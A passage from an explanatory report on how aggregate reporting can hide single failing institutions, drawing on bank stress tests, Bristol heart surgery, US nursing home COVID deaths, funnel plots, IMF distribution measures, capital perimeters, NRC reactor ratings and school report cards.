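Italy's Monte dei Paschi di Siena is a harder case for supporters of publication, because the published results may have sped up its loss of deposits without being the main cause. The bank had the largest remaining shortfall in the 2014 assessment, and its shares lost more than a fifth of their value on the next trading day. In the European test of July 2016, its capital fell below zero in the adverse scenario, the worst result of any bank. Customers withdrew billions of euros that year, but the withdrawals had started months before the July result, and the bank's bad loans were already notorious. Investors refused to put in new capital, and the Italian state rescued the bank in 2017.

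The evidence on runs is therefore thinner than the evidence on share prices. Event studies measure how shareholders react, whereas runs depend on depositors, and the 1930s comparison found somewhat smaller withdrawals from banks whose accounts were kept secret than from those whose accounts were published. The tests since 2009 suggest that supervisors can name weak banks without starting a panic if someone has already agreed to cover the banks' capital shortfalls, but they offer little guidance for a regulator without that funding.

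The Federal Reserve now publishes stress test results for each large US bank every year. Daly (2026) reported in *US Banks Ace Fed's 2026 Stress Test* that all 32 large banks passed in June 2026, with hypothetical losses of $708 billion. When every bank passes, readers learn little from the pass itself and need to compare the banks' capital ratios.

### The Bank of England alternates

The Bank of England began annual stress tests in 2014 and published the results for each bank. The Co-operative Bank was the only one of the eight largest UK lenders to fall short in the adverse scenario, according to GlobalCapital's *Co-op the only casualty of BoE's stress tests*. It stayed open, and its investors put in more capital three years later.

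The Bank has since moved to a two-year cycle. In 2024 its own staff ran a "desk-based" test, without asking the banks to submit projections. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2024) reported that the banks' aggregate capital ratio would stay above the required level in two severe scenarios. A pooled ratio above the required level guarantees only that at least one bank is above it.

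A full test with named results followed in December 2025. In its scenario, the UK economy shrank by 4.6% within a year, unemployment reached 8.5% and inflation reached 10%. The seven lenders tested provide 75% of lending to UK households and businesses, and none had to raise capital, as MLex's *UK's largest banks found resilient to shocks in latest stress test* (2025) reported. Nationwide, a building society, had a CET1 ratio of 14.5% at its lowest point, according to Mortgage Solutions' *UK banks able to support economy if house prices plummet* (2025). That is higher than the seven lenders' average of 14.2% in early 2026, when there was no crisis, so readers could learn little about Nationwide from the average.

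The Bank of England currently expects to publish individual banks' results only from its full test, which it runs every other year. In the years between, it does not expect to publish results "beyond an aggregate level". The Bank says it alternates mainly because a full test is a burden on banks. That explains why it runs a lighter test but not why it withholds the individual results, since publishing numbers it has already calculated would create no extra work for the banks.

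A better argument for withholding individual banks' results is that estimates staff make without the banks' help may be wrong for a single bank, though the errors partly cancel in the total if they are independent. A mistaken result published under a bank's own name could do damage. But this argument will soon be weaker. According to the Bank of England's *Stress testing major UK banks and building societies*, the Bank will use the same set of data templates for both kinds of test from 2027.

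#### The exercise of 2026

The Bank of England's main new exercise of 2026 covers private markets, in which funds lend to companies or buy them outright, away from public exchanges. According to the Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026), the Bank asked more than 40 firms how they would respond to a shock in which share prices fall 35%, inflation reaches 7% and the UK economy shrinks by 4%. The Bank wants to know what happens when the firms react to one another, for example if many of them sell at once. Aggregate results are a reasonable way to answer this question because it concerns the whole system. Under the Bank's policy, exploratory exercises of this kind are likely to produce only aggregate results.

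The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) still relied on the 2025 stress test to assess the banks' own strength. A large bank that weakened soon after that test could therefore have no new result published under its name until 2027, although it would still publish its ordinary accounts.

The test with results published for each bank does not cover smaller banks. The July report gives a single combined CET1 ratio for them, which rose from 18.1% to 19.0% in about six months. According to a note under the table, most of the increase came from a change in the sample of banks.

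### Insurers

The argument that publication could cause runs is weaker for life insurers. A pensioner who receives an annuity, a guaranteed income for life, generally can't withdraw the money that paid for it. Publication therefore can't start a run among annuity holders, though holders of some savings policies can cash them in. Publication can help the trustees of a company pension scheme, who may be about to transfer thousands of pensions permanently to one insurer.

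In 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, tested eleven large life insurers and for the first time published results for each firm. It did this for the main scenario, a severe fall in financial markets, but published only combined results for two exploratory scenarios. One of these tested funded reinsurance, an arrangement in which another insurer takes on both the pensions and the investments behind them. Each insurer had to take back the business it had passed to its most important partner. Insurers differ in how much they depend on a single partner, so a combined result is a poor guide to which insurers depend on one too heavily.

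The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority coordinates tests of insurance groups across the EU but has needed each group's consent to publish its individual results. In 2018 only a few of the 42 groups in its test agreed. Helaba, a German public-sector bank, similarly refused consent in 2011, days before publication, because the European Banking Authority would not count part of its capital, so the authority published results for 90 banks instead of 91.

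When supervisors need an insurer's consent to publish its results, strong insurers tend to be the ones that disclose, since they have more reason to agree. If nearly all the strong insurers agreed, investors would suspect the few that refused, and more insurers would feel pressure to publish. But when almost every insurer refuses, as in 2018, investors can infer very little from any one refusal, so a weak insurer can stay silent without standing out.

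## How did failing hospitals and care homes stay out of sight?

Suppose a country's surgeons perform 100,000 operations of one kind a year and 3% of the patients die. One hospital performs 1,000 of these operations. If its death rate doubles to 6%, 60 of its patients die instead of 30, but the national rate rises only from 3.00% to 3.03%. Chance alone commonly moves the yearly number of national deaths by about 50 in either direction, so even someone watching the national rate closely would have no reason to suspect a problem. If other hospitals are improving at the same time, the national rate may even fall.

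### Children's heart surgery in Bristol

In the 1980s and early 1990s, the Bristol Royal Infirmary was one of about a dozen English centres that operated on children's hearts. The public inquiry's report, *Learning from Bristol* (2001), estimates that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more children under the age of one died after open-heart surgery there than would have died at a typical English centre. Their death rate was probably double the rate elsewhere. The estimate is statistical, so it does not show which children would have survived at another hospital.

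The Society of Cardiothoracic Surgeons had run a voluntary national register of heart operations since 1977, and Bristol contributed to it. The Society collected anonymised figures on operations and deaths from each centre and sent the combined totals to heart surgeons, who decided whether to show them to anyone else. Bristol's surgeons could therefore use the register to compare their results with a national average, but not with the results of any other centre. Surgeons elsewhere could not use it to find out about Bristol.

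The national average death rate was also easy to dismiss. Surgeons suspected that some centres left out deaths, which would make the average too low and a poor centre look worse than it was. The register sorted patients by diagnosis instead of operation, which made it hard to judge results for the arterial switch, an operation on newborns whose two main arteries leave the heart the wrong way round. The totals also took about 18 months to arrive.

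Bristol treated so few babies that it took several years of results to rule out chance. The gap between Bristol and the national figures became statistically significant with the 1988 data, and the 1989 data widened it. But Bristol's surgeons would have received those national totals only in 1990 and 1991, just as their own results for 1990 came out well. They concluded that the worst was over. When the results worsened again, they blamed small numbers and unusually sick patients. The Inquiry's statisticians later found that differences between patients did not explain the deaths.

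#### Who could have noticed

Several bodies had some of the information needed to compare Bristol with other centres, or might have been expected to ask for it.

| Who | What they had | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bristol's heart surgeons | Their own records and the national totals | Expected results to improve with experience |
| The national group that funded the service | Reports from 1989 and 1992 with death rates for each centre | Treated quality as someone else's responsibility |
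| The Department of Health | A national database of hospital stays, with poor data before 1991 | Used it for planning |
| The local health authority | Bristol's results for 1987 | Noted that it had no national indicators to judge them by |
| The Royal College of Surgeons | Access to the hospital on inspection visits | Assessed the training of surgeons, not their results |

The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry found that each body assumed another was checking the quality of care, and concluded that "no one was doing it." The local health authority later asked the hospital for its internal reviews of care, but the committee responsible considered them commercially sensitive. The hospital's own board did not see that committee's reports until October 1995.

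Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist at the hospital, began collecting data on the operations in 1989. In 1994 he gave an envelope of data to a Department of Health official, who referred the matter back to the hospital.

The anonymous register therefore explains only part of the failure. It kept Bristol's results from parents and from surgeons elsewhere, but the Inquiry described Bristol as "awash with data", and the funding group had results for each centre and did not act on them.

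#### Finding the excess deaths

In *An initial synthesis of statistical sources*, Spiegelhalter (1999) set out the comparison that nobody had made at the time. He removed Bristol from the national data and estimated how a typical centre among the other 11 would have performed with Bristol's patients. He did not compare Bristol with the pooled rate because a few large centres can dominate it.

In hospital records of open-heart operations on children of all ages between 1991 and March 1995, the death rate was 14% in Bristol and 7% at the other centres. Spiegelhalter estimated that a typical centre would have had about 34 fewer deaths than Bristol's 62. If Bristol had performed a twelfth of the country's operations, including its results would have raised the national death rate only from 7% to 7.6%.

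The choice of categories greatly affected how large the problem at Bristol appeared. For the group that roughly corresponds to switch operations, the hospital records put the death rate at 58% in Bristol and 10% elsewhere. The surgeons' register, which covered a longer period and grouped patients differently, gave rates of 19% in Bristol and 13% elsewhere.

Spiegelhalter also found that another centre appeared to have a similar excess of deaths among children over one year old. He did not know which centre, because the analysts did not have the other centres' names.

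#### What changed

The Inquiry recommended that patients be able to compare hospitals, services and consultants' units, and that one independent office monitor results nationally. It also proposed that any centre operating on the hearts of very young children have two trained surgeons, each performing 40 to 50 open-heart operations on such children each year.

England and Wales now have much better data on these operations than they did in the late 1980s. The regional health manager told the Inquiry that the records at that time did not even show whether patients had left hospital dead or alive. *Retrospective Cohort Study of Additional Procedures and Transplant‐Free Survival* draws on a national audit to which hospitals had to report every such procedure from April 2000, with outside checks on the data. *Risk Models for Monitoring Postoperative Complication Rates After Paediatric Cardiac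 Surgery* uses the same kind of compulsory data to follow 22,423 episodes of surgery between 2015 and 2021, each for 30 days after the operation.

### US nursing homes in 2020

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, US federal officials announced that more than 140 nursing homes had at least one infected resident, but would not name the homes or say where they were. The Independent's *Coronavirus* reported that this angered families and emergency workers, who could not tell which homes were dangerous to enter.

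The federal government had no complete count of COVID-19 outbreaks and deaths in nursing homes. It had not required the homes to report them, according to KFF's *State Reporting of Cases and Deaths Due to COVID-19* (2020). The Associated Press instead kept a tally from state health departments and news reports, which rose from about 450 deaths to at least 4,412 in two weeks in spring 2020, according to PBS's *Feds under pressure to publicly track nursing home outbreaks*.

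#### What the states released

States varied widely in how they disclosed nursing home outbreaks. Baltimore Brew's *At least 19 states disclose names of nursing homes with coronavirus outbreaks* (2020) found that Maryland named a home only after a major outbreak, typically when residents had already died. Families learned of many other outbreaks from staff and social media.

Missouri published the number of affected homes, other care facilities and prisons in each county. St. Louis Public Radio's *Missouri health officials won't name nursing homes* reported that the state's health director said the law prevented him from naming them. New York had more than 2,200 nursing home deaths by the time of the PBS report, the most of any state, but refused to give details of specific outbreaks. Its health commissioner, Howard Zucker, argued that even a total for each home could violate residents' privacy.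 That is plausible for a home with a handful of residents but much less so for one with 200, and at least 19 other states had published names.

Louisiana released less information about individual homes as the outbreak grew. It first confirmed infections and deaths at named homes, then published only the names, and finally only statewide totals. The Associated Press (2020) pointed out that readers could no longer tell whether the worst outbreaks were concentrated in a few homes. A total of 200 deaths, for example, could mean 20 deaths at each of ten homes or two at each of 100. In the first case, the state might send emergency staff to the ten homes, while the second would suggest that protection was inadequate across the state.

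#### The federal rule of May 2020

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates nursing homes, then required each home to report its own data. CMS's *Daily Digest Bulletin* (2020) announced that all 15,000 homes would report directly to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for the first time, with the first week's figures due by 17 May. The rule took effect on 8 May and required a report at least every seven days, according to JD Supra's *CMS Details Enforcement of COVID-19*. The homes also had to inform residents and their families, according to a CMS memo (2020).

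CMS planned to publish the figures every week under each home's name. But homes did not have to report anything from before 8 May, according to Provider Magazine's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule on SNF’s COVID-19 Reporting Requirements*. A home that had lost dozens of residents in April could have few deaths in the federal data, and a family comparing homes that summer might have thought it was among the safer ones.

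#### Deaths in hospital

New York's total was also too low. The state's attorney general, Letitia James, requested information from 62 homes, about a tenth of those in the state. In January 2021 she reported a preliminary finding that the state health department might have undercounted residents' deaths by as much as 50%. *Number of NY nursing home residents lost to COVID-19 underreported* (Romero, 2021) attributes the undercount mainly to the department leaving out residents who died after moving to a hospital. Governor Andrew Cuomo had defended this method in August 2020, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *New York AG finds COVID-19 nursing home deaths vastly underreported* (2021).

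Hours after James published her report, Zucker released new figures showing 9,786 confirmed deaths among nursing home residents, 5,957 in the homes and 3,829 in hospitals, according to Altamont Enterprise's *AG reports more nursing home residents died of COVID-19 than state data* (2021). The old method had left out the hospital deaths, which were 39% of the confirmed total. With presumed cases included, the total was 12,743, about 42% more than the department had previously published, according to Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *AG report* (2021).

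Zucker stressed that nursing home residents accounted for 28% of New York's confirmed deaths, compared with 35% nationally. If he had counted only residents who died in the homes, the share would have been 17%. Comparing that figure with the shares in states that also counted residents' deaths in hospitals would have made New York's homes look far safer than they were.

This error would have remained even if the state had named each home. Suppose two homes each lose 20 residents, but one sends 15 of them to hospital before they die. If the state counts only deaths on the premises, it reports five deaths at that home and 20 at the other. Law360's *NY Health Officials Underreported COVID-19 Deaths, AG Finds* (2021) reported that the investigation also found greater risks at homes with fewer staff and poor compliance with infection rules. No one could tell from a state total which homes had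 either problem.

### When small numbers raise false alarms

Publishing a result for every hospital creates the opposite danger, that some will look bad by chance. If 50 hospitals each perform 100 operations a year, all with a true death rate of 3%, about four of them will have six or more deaths in a typical year, at least double the expected three. A newspaper that ranked all 50 would put one of these hospitals at the bottom, even though its true death rate is the same as the others'.

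Statisticians use a funnel plot to allow for this. Each hospital is a dot, placed further right the more operations it performs and higher the more of its patients die. A horizontal line marks the national rate, *p*. Above and below it run two limits, calculated for a hospital with *n* operations as:

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how much a hospital's rate typically differs from *p* by chance. It shrinks as *n* grows, so the two limits converge from left to right and form the funnel. A hospital's rate rarely falls outside the limits by chance alone. The table shows the example of a hospital with a death rate of 6% when the national rate is 3%.

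| Operations | Upper limit | Deaths at a rate of 6% | Above the limit? | Chance of exceeding the limit if the true rate is 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.1% | 6 | No | 15% |
| 300 | 5.95% | 18 | Barely | About half |
| 1,000 | 4.6% | 60 | Yes | 96% |

At the smallest hospital, patients face twice the normal risk, but the plot will usually not show it. Combining three years of results would make the problem easier to detect, but avoidable deaths would continue for two more years. Earlier good results could also hide a recent decline when the years are combined.

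Bristol's 62 deaths at a rate of 14% imply about 440 open-heart operations over roughly four years. With a death rate of 7% elsewhere, the funnel's upper limit for 440 operations is 10.6%, so Bristol was far outside it. For a single year of about 110 operations, the limit is 14.3%, so a year at twice the normal death rate would have stayed just inside. This rough calculation ignores the patients' ages and the types of operation, but it suggests why one bad year proved little to the surgeons.

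Results for single procedures are even weaker evidence. In the hospital records, 60% of Bristol's patients died after surgery for truncus arteriosus, a rare heart defect, compared with 31% elsewhere. Spiegelhalter judged that the difference could be due to chance.

Some hospitals take sicker patients than others, and no set of records captures every difference between patients. Hospitals' results therefore vary by more than chance even when care is equally good. A simple funnel plot leaves out this extra variation because it assumes that every hospital treats similar patients. Spiegelhalter allowed for it by measuring how much the other centres differed from one another.

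Publishers can also withhold results that are based on too few cases, as US states do for small groups of pupils in school reports. This prevents false alarms but also hides real failures.

### Surgeons' report cards

After the Bristol scandal, British heart surgeons came under political pressure to publish their own death rates. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* describes the compromise their professional society chose in 2003. For first-time coronary bypass operations, which route blood around a blocked artery, the society named every consultant surgeon but, instead of their death rates, published only whether each one met its standard. The standard was to fall within 99.99% limits around the national average.

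Those limits are wider than the usual funnel. With a national death rate of 3%, a surgeon who performed 100 operations could have a rate of up to 9.6% and still meet the standard. The society was unlikely to accuse a competent surgeon by mistake, but patients could learn little from a pass. The *Guardian* newspaper later used freedom of information law to obtain and publish surgeons' death rates, some of them not adjusted for how ill the patients were.

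New York State had gone further a decade earlier. It began collecting data on every bypass operation in 1989 and soon published death rates for named hospitals. It released surgeons' results after the newspaper *Newsday* sued for them. To adjust the rates for risk, the state used each patient's age and illnesses to estimate their chance of dying, then compared each hospital's deaths with the number expected from those estimates.

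#### Did publication save lives?

*Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan and colleagues, 1994) covered 57,187 patients at all 30 hospitals in the state that performed the operation. Between 1989 and 1992, the risk-adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% to 2.45%, a drop of 41%.

The unadjusted rate fell by only 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%. The rest of the improvement came from the adjustment, because hospitals recorded their patients as sicker each year. The patients may really have been sicker, but hospitals also had a reason to record every illness, since that raised the number of deaths the state expected. Green and Wintfeld noted in a 1995 critique that the recorded share of patients with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% in two years. A change that large is hard to explain by patients' health alone.

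The study also had no comparison group. Ghali and colleagues found in 1997 that deaths after bypass surgery had fallen by a similar proportion in Massachusetts, which published no report cards, as in New York. But Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that among patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationwide.

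#### Did surgeons avoid the sickest patients?

A surgeon with three deaths in 100 operations has a death rate of 3%, and one more death raises it to 4%. A surgeon who doubts that the state's risk adjustment fully allows for a very sick patient can protect that rate by refusing to operate. If the patient then dies without surgery, the death does not appear in any surgeon's figures.

Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite tested for this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to follow elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania, which had introduced report cards, with changes in states that had not. They measured how sick patients were by hospital spending on each one in the year before. After the report cards came out, this spending fell by roughly 4% to 5% among bypass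 patients relative to the trend elsewhere, which suggests that surgeons were choosing healthier patients. Costs rose overall and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest.

Both main studies could be right about the patients they covered. Hannan and colleagues counted people who had surgery. The death rate in that group falls if surgeons operate better, but also if they turn away the patients most likely to die. Dranove and colleagues counted everyone who might have needed surgery, which better tests whether publication helped patients as a whole. But they studied only elderly heart-attack patients, who were a minority of those having bypasses, and only the first years of the report cards. Peterson and colleagues found no sign that older New Yorkers were losing access to surgery or increasingly leaving the state for it.

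The evidence suggests that bypass surgery in New York became safer, though by less than 41%, and that some very sick patients were worse off as a result. Publishing deaths among everyone admitted with a heart attack, alongside deaths after surgery, would make it harder for a hospital to improve its record by refusing to operate.

### Maternity units in England

Small numbers are an even greater problem in childbirth, because deaths are rare. In England about four babies in every 1,000 are stillborn. At that rate, a hospital with 5,000 births a year would have about 20 stillbirths, and the upper limit of a funnel plot would be about 33. If the hospital's rate were 50% above the national rate, it would have about 30 stillbirths and stay inside the funnel. Over three years it would have about 90, which is above the combined limit of 83.

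Researchers at MBRRACE-UK, a national programme that investigates deaths of mothers and babies, already publish death rates for named hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. They adjust the rates for differences between mothers. They also pull the rates of small trusts towards the average, which reduces false alarms but makes a small failing trust look more ordinary. The figures come out more than a year after the births.

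Bill Kirkup, a doctor who had investigated deaths at maternity units in north-west England, led an inquiry into the East Kent trust. His report, *Reading the Signals* (2022), examined 202 cases between 2009 and 2020 and found that 45 of the 65 babies who died might have survived if staff had followed national standards. Kirkup's first recommendation was a task force to introduce compulsory nationwide measures that can distinguish a real problem from chance and identify outlying units.

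The government announced a national investigation into maternity care in June 2025, and in August it appointed Valerie Amos, a former UN official, to lead the work. It named 14 trusts for her to examine, including East Kent. In December Amos noted that earlier reviews had produced nearly 750 recommendations. The government planned to publish her final report in spring 2026.

The government also promised every maternity service a new warning system, the Maternity Outcomes Signal System, by November 2025. It uses recent records to alert a unit when serious events around birth, such as stillbirths, exceed the expected number. This addresses the delay in the published figures, but a unit can still exceed the expected number by chance. If the NHS sets the alarm to go off after fewer deaths, it will have to investigate more units where nothing is wrong.

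## Which reporting rules bring a single failing institution into view?

Parents of children at Bristol saw no results for any heart surgery centre, while patients in New York could look up a hospital by name. A regulator has several choices between those extremes. The table below applies five levels of disclosure to the five invented banks, each of which must hold capital equal to at least 8% of its assets.

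| What the regulator publishes | Figures for the five banks | What a reader learns | What the reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total only | 11.6% | At least one bank passes | Whether any bank fails |
| The total, the number failing and the sum of shortfalls | 11.6%, 2 banks, 4.0 | Two banks are in breach and together lack 4.0 | Which two, how large they are and how the 4.0 divides between them |
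| Distribution measures | For example, a minimum of 2.5% and a median of 11% | The weakest bank is far below 8%, and at least three banks pass | Whether one bank fails or two, and which |
| An unnamed row for each bank | 13%, 12%, 11%, 5%, 2.5% | Every ratio, so the reader can apply a different threshold | Which bank each row describes |
| Named publication | The whole table | D and E are in breach, and E is the weaker | Whether the accounts are right and what has happened since |

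Depositors at bank E can learn that they should worry about their own bank only if its figures are published under its name. The other levels can still help them indirectly, because a legislator who reads that two banks lack 4.0 can ask the regulator what it is doing about them. Nobody would think to ask that after reading 11.6%.

Real arrangements often fall between these levels. The FDIC publishes the number of banks on its problem-bank list and their total assets but not their shortfall, while the Basel Committee publishes a sum of shortfalls without the number of banks. The Bristol inquiry's statisticians had separate rows of data for the other heart centres, without the centres' names. NASA's database of aviation reports permanently uses unnamed entries, one for each incident rather than each airline.

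### The IMF's distribution measures

After the financial crisis, the G20 countries asked the IMF to develop standard measures of the differences between banks. The IMF tested some with 35 volunteers, who reported no significant burden, and added them to its guide for national compilers in 2019. It recommends them for at least seven indicators, including capital, bad loans and profits, and accepts monthly, quarterly or annual figures. The guide is advisory, so countries face no penalty for ignoring it.

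The recommended quartiles don't reveal either failure among the five banks. A compiler ranks the banks from the lowest ratio to the highest and adds up their assets in that order, giving running totals of 40, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000. The first quartile is the ratio of the bank at which the running total passes a quarter of all assets, or 250, which is bank B's 12%. The median is 12.5%, halfway between B and A, because the running total at B is exactly half of all assets. The third quartile is A's 13%. Together, D and E own a tenth of the assets, which is too little to affect any of the three figures.

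The IMF chose this weighting because, if each bank counted equally, a country with many tiny, troubled banks would look unstable even though the danger to its financial system was small. The weighting is sensible for judging the system but poor for finding a failing bank. With equal weights, the first quartile of the five banks would be 5%, which is bank D's figure.

Weighting can hide many failing banks, as it does in the guide's worked example of 15 fictional banks with ratios from 2.1% to 13.8%. Seven would fail to meet a minimum of 8%, yet the weighted first quartile is 8.15% because those seven own only about a fifth of the assets.

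Two of the other recommended measures do react to D and E. The weighted standard deviation measures how far the banks' ratios typically lie from the sector's ratio R. With *r* as a bank's ratio and *w* as its share of assets, the formulas are:

standard deviation σ = √(sum of w × (r − R)²)

skewness = (sum of w × (r − R)³) / σ³

The standard deviation is 2.6 percentage points for the five banks and would be 0.7 for A, B and C alone. Skewness, which shows whether the outliers are mostly low or high, is −2.5 for the five banks, which indicates a tail of weak ones. But it would also be negative, at −0.8, for A, B and C, which all pass, so a negative value is a reason to investigate, not proof of a failure.

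The IMF uses invented data for 20 banks to illustrate how a change in an aggregate statistic can be traced to a single bank. The skewness of the banks' return on assets turned negative, and the underlying figures showed that one bank's return had dropped from 0.25% to −30.90% in a year. A supervisor could check those figures, but a member of the public would have only the skewness.

The pilot included the minimum, which shows whether any bank is below a common threshold, but the 2019 list leaves it out. Confidentiality is a likely reason, since the minimum is one bank's actual result. To protect confidentiality, the IMF also wants at least 28 banks before a country reports quartiles and at least seven before it reports the other measures. A country with five banks would publish none of these measures, although the IMF allows some flexibility where a few banks dominate.

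The IMF now publishes a dataset of these figures, *Financial Soundness Indicators (FSI), Concentration and Distribution Measures*. It makes countries easier to compare, but readers looking for a single weak bank need each bank's accounts.

### Accounts for each bank

In the US, the eCFR's *§ 304.3 Reports* requires every bank with federal deposit insurance to file a Call Report, a standard set of accounts covering all its assets and liabilities. Banks file it every quarter, and the FDIC directs the public to data on specific banks. A depositor at bank E could find the breach by dividing 1 by 40.

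An officer of the bank must declare that the report is correct, and at least two other directors must sign to confirm this. An older copy of the statute, OpenJurist's *12 USC 1817*, sets out the penalties for state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System. The maximum is $2,000 a day for an inadvertent error or a slightly late report and $20,000 a day for other false or missing reports. A bank that knowingly or recklessly files false figures can owe up to $1 million or 1% of its assets a day, whichever is less. For bank E, with assets of $40 million, that would be $400,000 a day. These statutory amounts don't include later adjustments for inflation.

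These penalties apply to bad reporting, so a bank does not incur them by honestly reporting a bad ratio. Separately, supervisors must restrict a bank or require it to take remedial steps as its capital falls below set levels.

Filing costs money, and some banks told regulators that the form collects more information than supervision requires. In the Federal Register's *Request for Information* (2025), the three federal agencies that supervise banks asked how to shorten the form. Most banks with assets under $5 billion can already file a shorter version in the first and third quarters, and the agencies were considering one for much larger banks. Any cut would leave bank E's name on its report, but it could remove the line that reveals a problem like Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses.

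#### Pillar 3

Outside the United States, the most widely used set of public bank disclosures is Pillar 3 of the Basel framework. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *DIS10 Definitions and applications* requires an internationally active bank to publish tables of its capital and risks, some quarterly and others every six or twelve months, at the same time as its financial report. A senior officer must confirm in writing that the bank followed its own controls in preparing the tables. According to BIS's *Pillar 3 framework*, the bank does not need to have them audited.

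A bank can leave out an item if publishing it would reveal confidential information or break the law, but it must say that it has done so, explain why and give more general information instead. It can also leave out figures it considers immaterial, but it must describe the excluded business and state that business's total risk-weighted assets, so that readers can at least see how much is missing.

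The Committee cannot fine banks, so enforcement depends on national law and supervisors. According to the BIS, it has also consulted on making the tables machine-readable, which would make it much easier to compare hundreds of banks and identify the weakest.

A Call Report covers one insured bank, whereas a Pillar 3 report normally covers the whole group under the top parent company. The main Pillar 3 tables can therefore leave out a breach at one bank, as the joint report for C and D did.

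### Why banks must pass as a group and one by one

A figure's perimeter is the set of companies it covers. Supervisors often apply capital rules to two perimeters, the group and each bank within it. For example, the Federal Register (2025) describes US leverage standards that apply to the largest bank holding companies and to the banks they own. Two invented groups show what a test at each perimeter can detect, again with a minimum of 8%. In both groups, a parent bank owns all the shares in a subsidiary bank.

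| | Assets | Capital | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1: parent alone | 800 | 100 | 12.5% |
| Group 1: subsidiary | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Group 1: combined | 990 | 100 | 10.1% |
| Group 2: parent alone | 1,080 | 90 | 8.3% |
| Group 2: subsidiary | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| Group 2: combined | 2,000 | 90 | 4.5% |

Group 1 is sound as a whole, but its subsidiary needs capital of 16 and has 10. If the subsidiary lost 15 on its loans, it would owe its depositors more than it owned. The parent could cover the gap, but because it is a separate company, it might accept the loss of its 10 and let the subsidiary fail. US law requires holding companies to support the banks they own, but capital already in the subsidiary is safer for its depositors than capital a regulator still has to get from the parent.

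In Group 2, each bank passes on its own accounts, but the group as a whole fails badly. The parent's assets include its shares in the subsidiary, worth 80, and the same 80 is the subsidiary's entire capital. Combining the accounts cancels the shares against that capital, leaving only 90 of capital against 2,000 of loans to outsiders. Supervisors can also catch this by making the parent subtract the shares from its own capital and assets, which would leave it with a capital ratio of 1%.

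EU law lets supervisors waive the separate test for a subsidiary in the same member state as its parent if, among other conditions, nothing is expected to stop the parent from promptly transferring capital to it. That condition addresses the risk in Group 1.

Public disclosure reveals less about individual banks than supervision does. Better Regulation's *Principle 28* (2024) reproduces the Basel standard that supervisors should ensure publication of information for the group and, "where appropriate", for the individual bank. A version of the Pillar 3 rules on the website of Scotiabank, a Canadian bank, generally doesn't require disclosure for individual banks within a group, except for the capital ratios of significant subsidiaries. It gives limits on moving money within a group as one reason for the exception. A subsidiary may not count as "significant" even if it matters a great deal to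 its own depositors, as when a small country's largest bank belongs to a very large foreign group.

### Indicators for each nuclear reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a smaller reporting unit than most regulators. Since 2000 it has rated each reactor separately, even where a company runs two on the same site. Operators report performance indicators every quarter, such as the rate of unplanned emergency shutdowns, and the NRC posts the results on its website. Its inspectors also check the figures.

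The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives each indicator of a reactor's performance a colour. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, the NRC set the threshold between green and white, the two best colours, at a level that 95% of reactors had bettered in the past. The thresholds for yellow and red mostly reflect the risk of an accident. Under its inspection manual, the NRC may increase oversight after a white result, takes specific action after a yellow one, and considers red an unacceptable loss of safety margin.

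The NRC combines the indicators with inspection findings to place each reactor in one of five columns. Oversight increases from routine inspection in column 1 to attention from the agency's headquarters in columns 4 and 5, according to *Reactor Performance* (2024), published by Beyond Nuclear, a group that opposes nuclear power. Because the ratings are public, the group could assemble every reactor's record from 2000 to 2023.

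The main consequence of a poor rating is closer supervision, which an operator has good reason to avoid. The NRC acknowledges that sending the indicators is formally voluntary, but its inspectors would visit even if an operator didn't send them.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators set up to review one another's plants, also collects data from more than 400 reactors worldwide. World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative* reported that WANO now receives about 60 indicators from each reactor every quarter, including early signs of trouble such as a growing maintenance backlog.

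The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US trade body, has presented results from this data as industry-wide figures. Its *U.S. Nuclear Industry Posted Strong Safety Performance in 2011, WANO Results Show* gave medians. *US Reactor Fleet Set Record Levels Of Safety And Reliability In 2015* (Dalton, 2016) reported NEI's claim that the country's 99 reactors had met or exceeded their goals "as a group". In 2015 the NRC had three of those reactors in column 4, two at Arkansas Nuclear One and one at Pilgrim in Massachusetts.

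Both accounts can be accurate, since they measure different things. But people near Pilgrim could not have learned the plant's rating from a median or a group result.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes its safety indicators and withholds only the details of its plant security ratings, so that they can't help an attacker, according to its notice. Other regulators could likewise withhold only the items that would cause harm, instead of every result.

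### Results for each group of pupils

A school's own average can hide a group of pupils that the school is failing. Suppose 240 of a school's 300 pupils pass a test, a rate of 80%. If 25 of the pupils have disabilities and only five of them pass, their rate is 20%. The rate for the other 275 is 85%.

The Every Student Succeeds Act, a US federal law of 2015, requires states to test pupils and publish annual report cards with separate results for major racial and ethnic groups, pupils from poor families, pupils with disabilities and pupils still learning English. The Center on Standards and Assessment Implementation's *CSAI Update* (2017) lists what the cards must contain. States also report results by sex and for homeless children, children in foster care and children from military families, but they don't have to judge schools on these results.

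The law also attaches consequences to some of the results. If one of the main groups does consistently badly, the state must identify the school, even if the school's overall average is good. The school must then draw up a plan to improve that group's results. This makes the law stronger than a rule that only requires publication, but it also gives schools a reason to keep a group out of the count.

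### How institutions get around the rules

Detailed results for a named institution can still mislead if the institution influences which day, group or reporting boundary they cover. Each of these weaknesses has a partial remedy.

#### Tidying up for the reporting date

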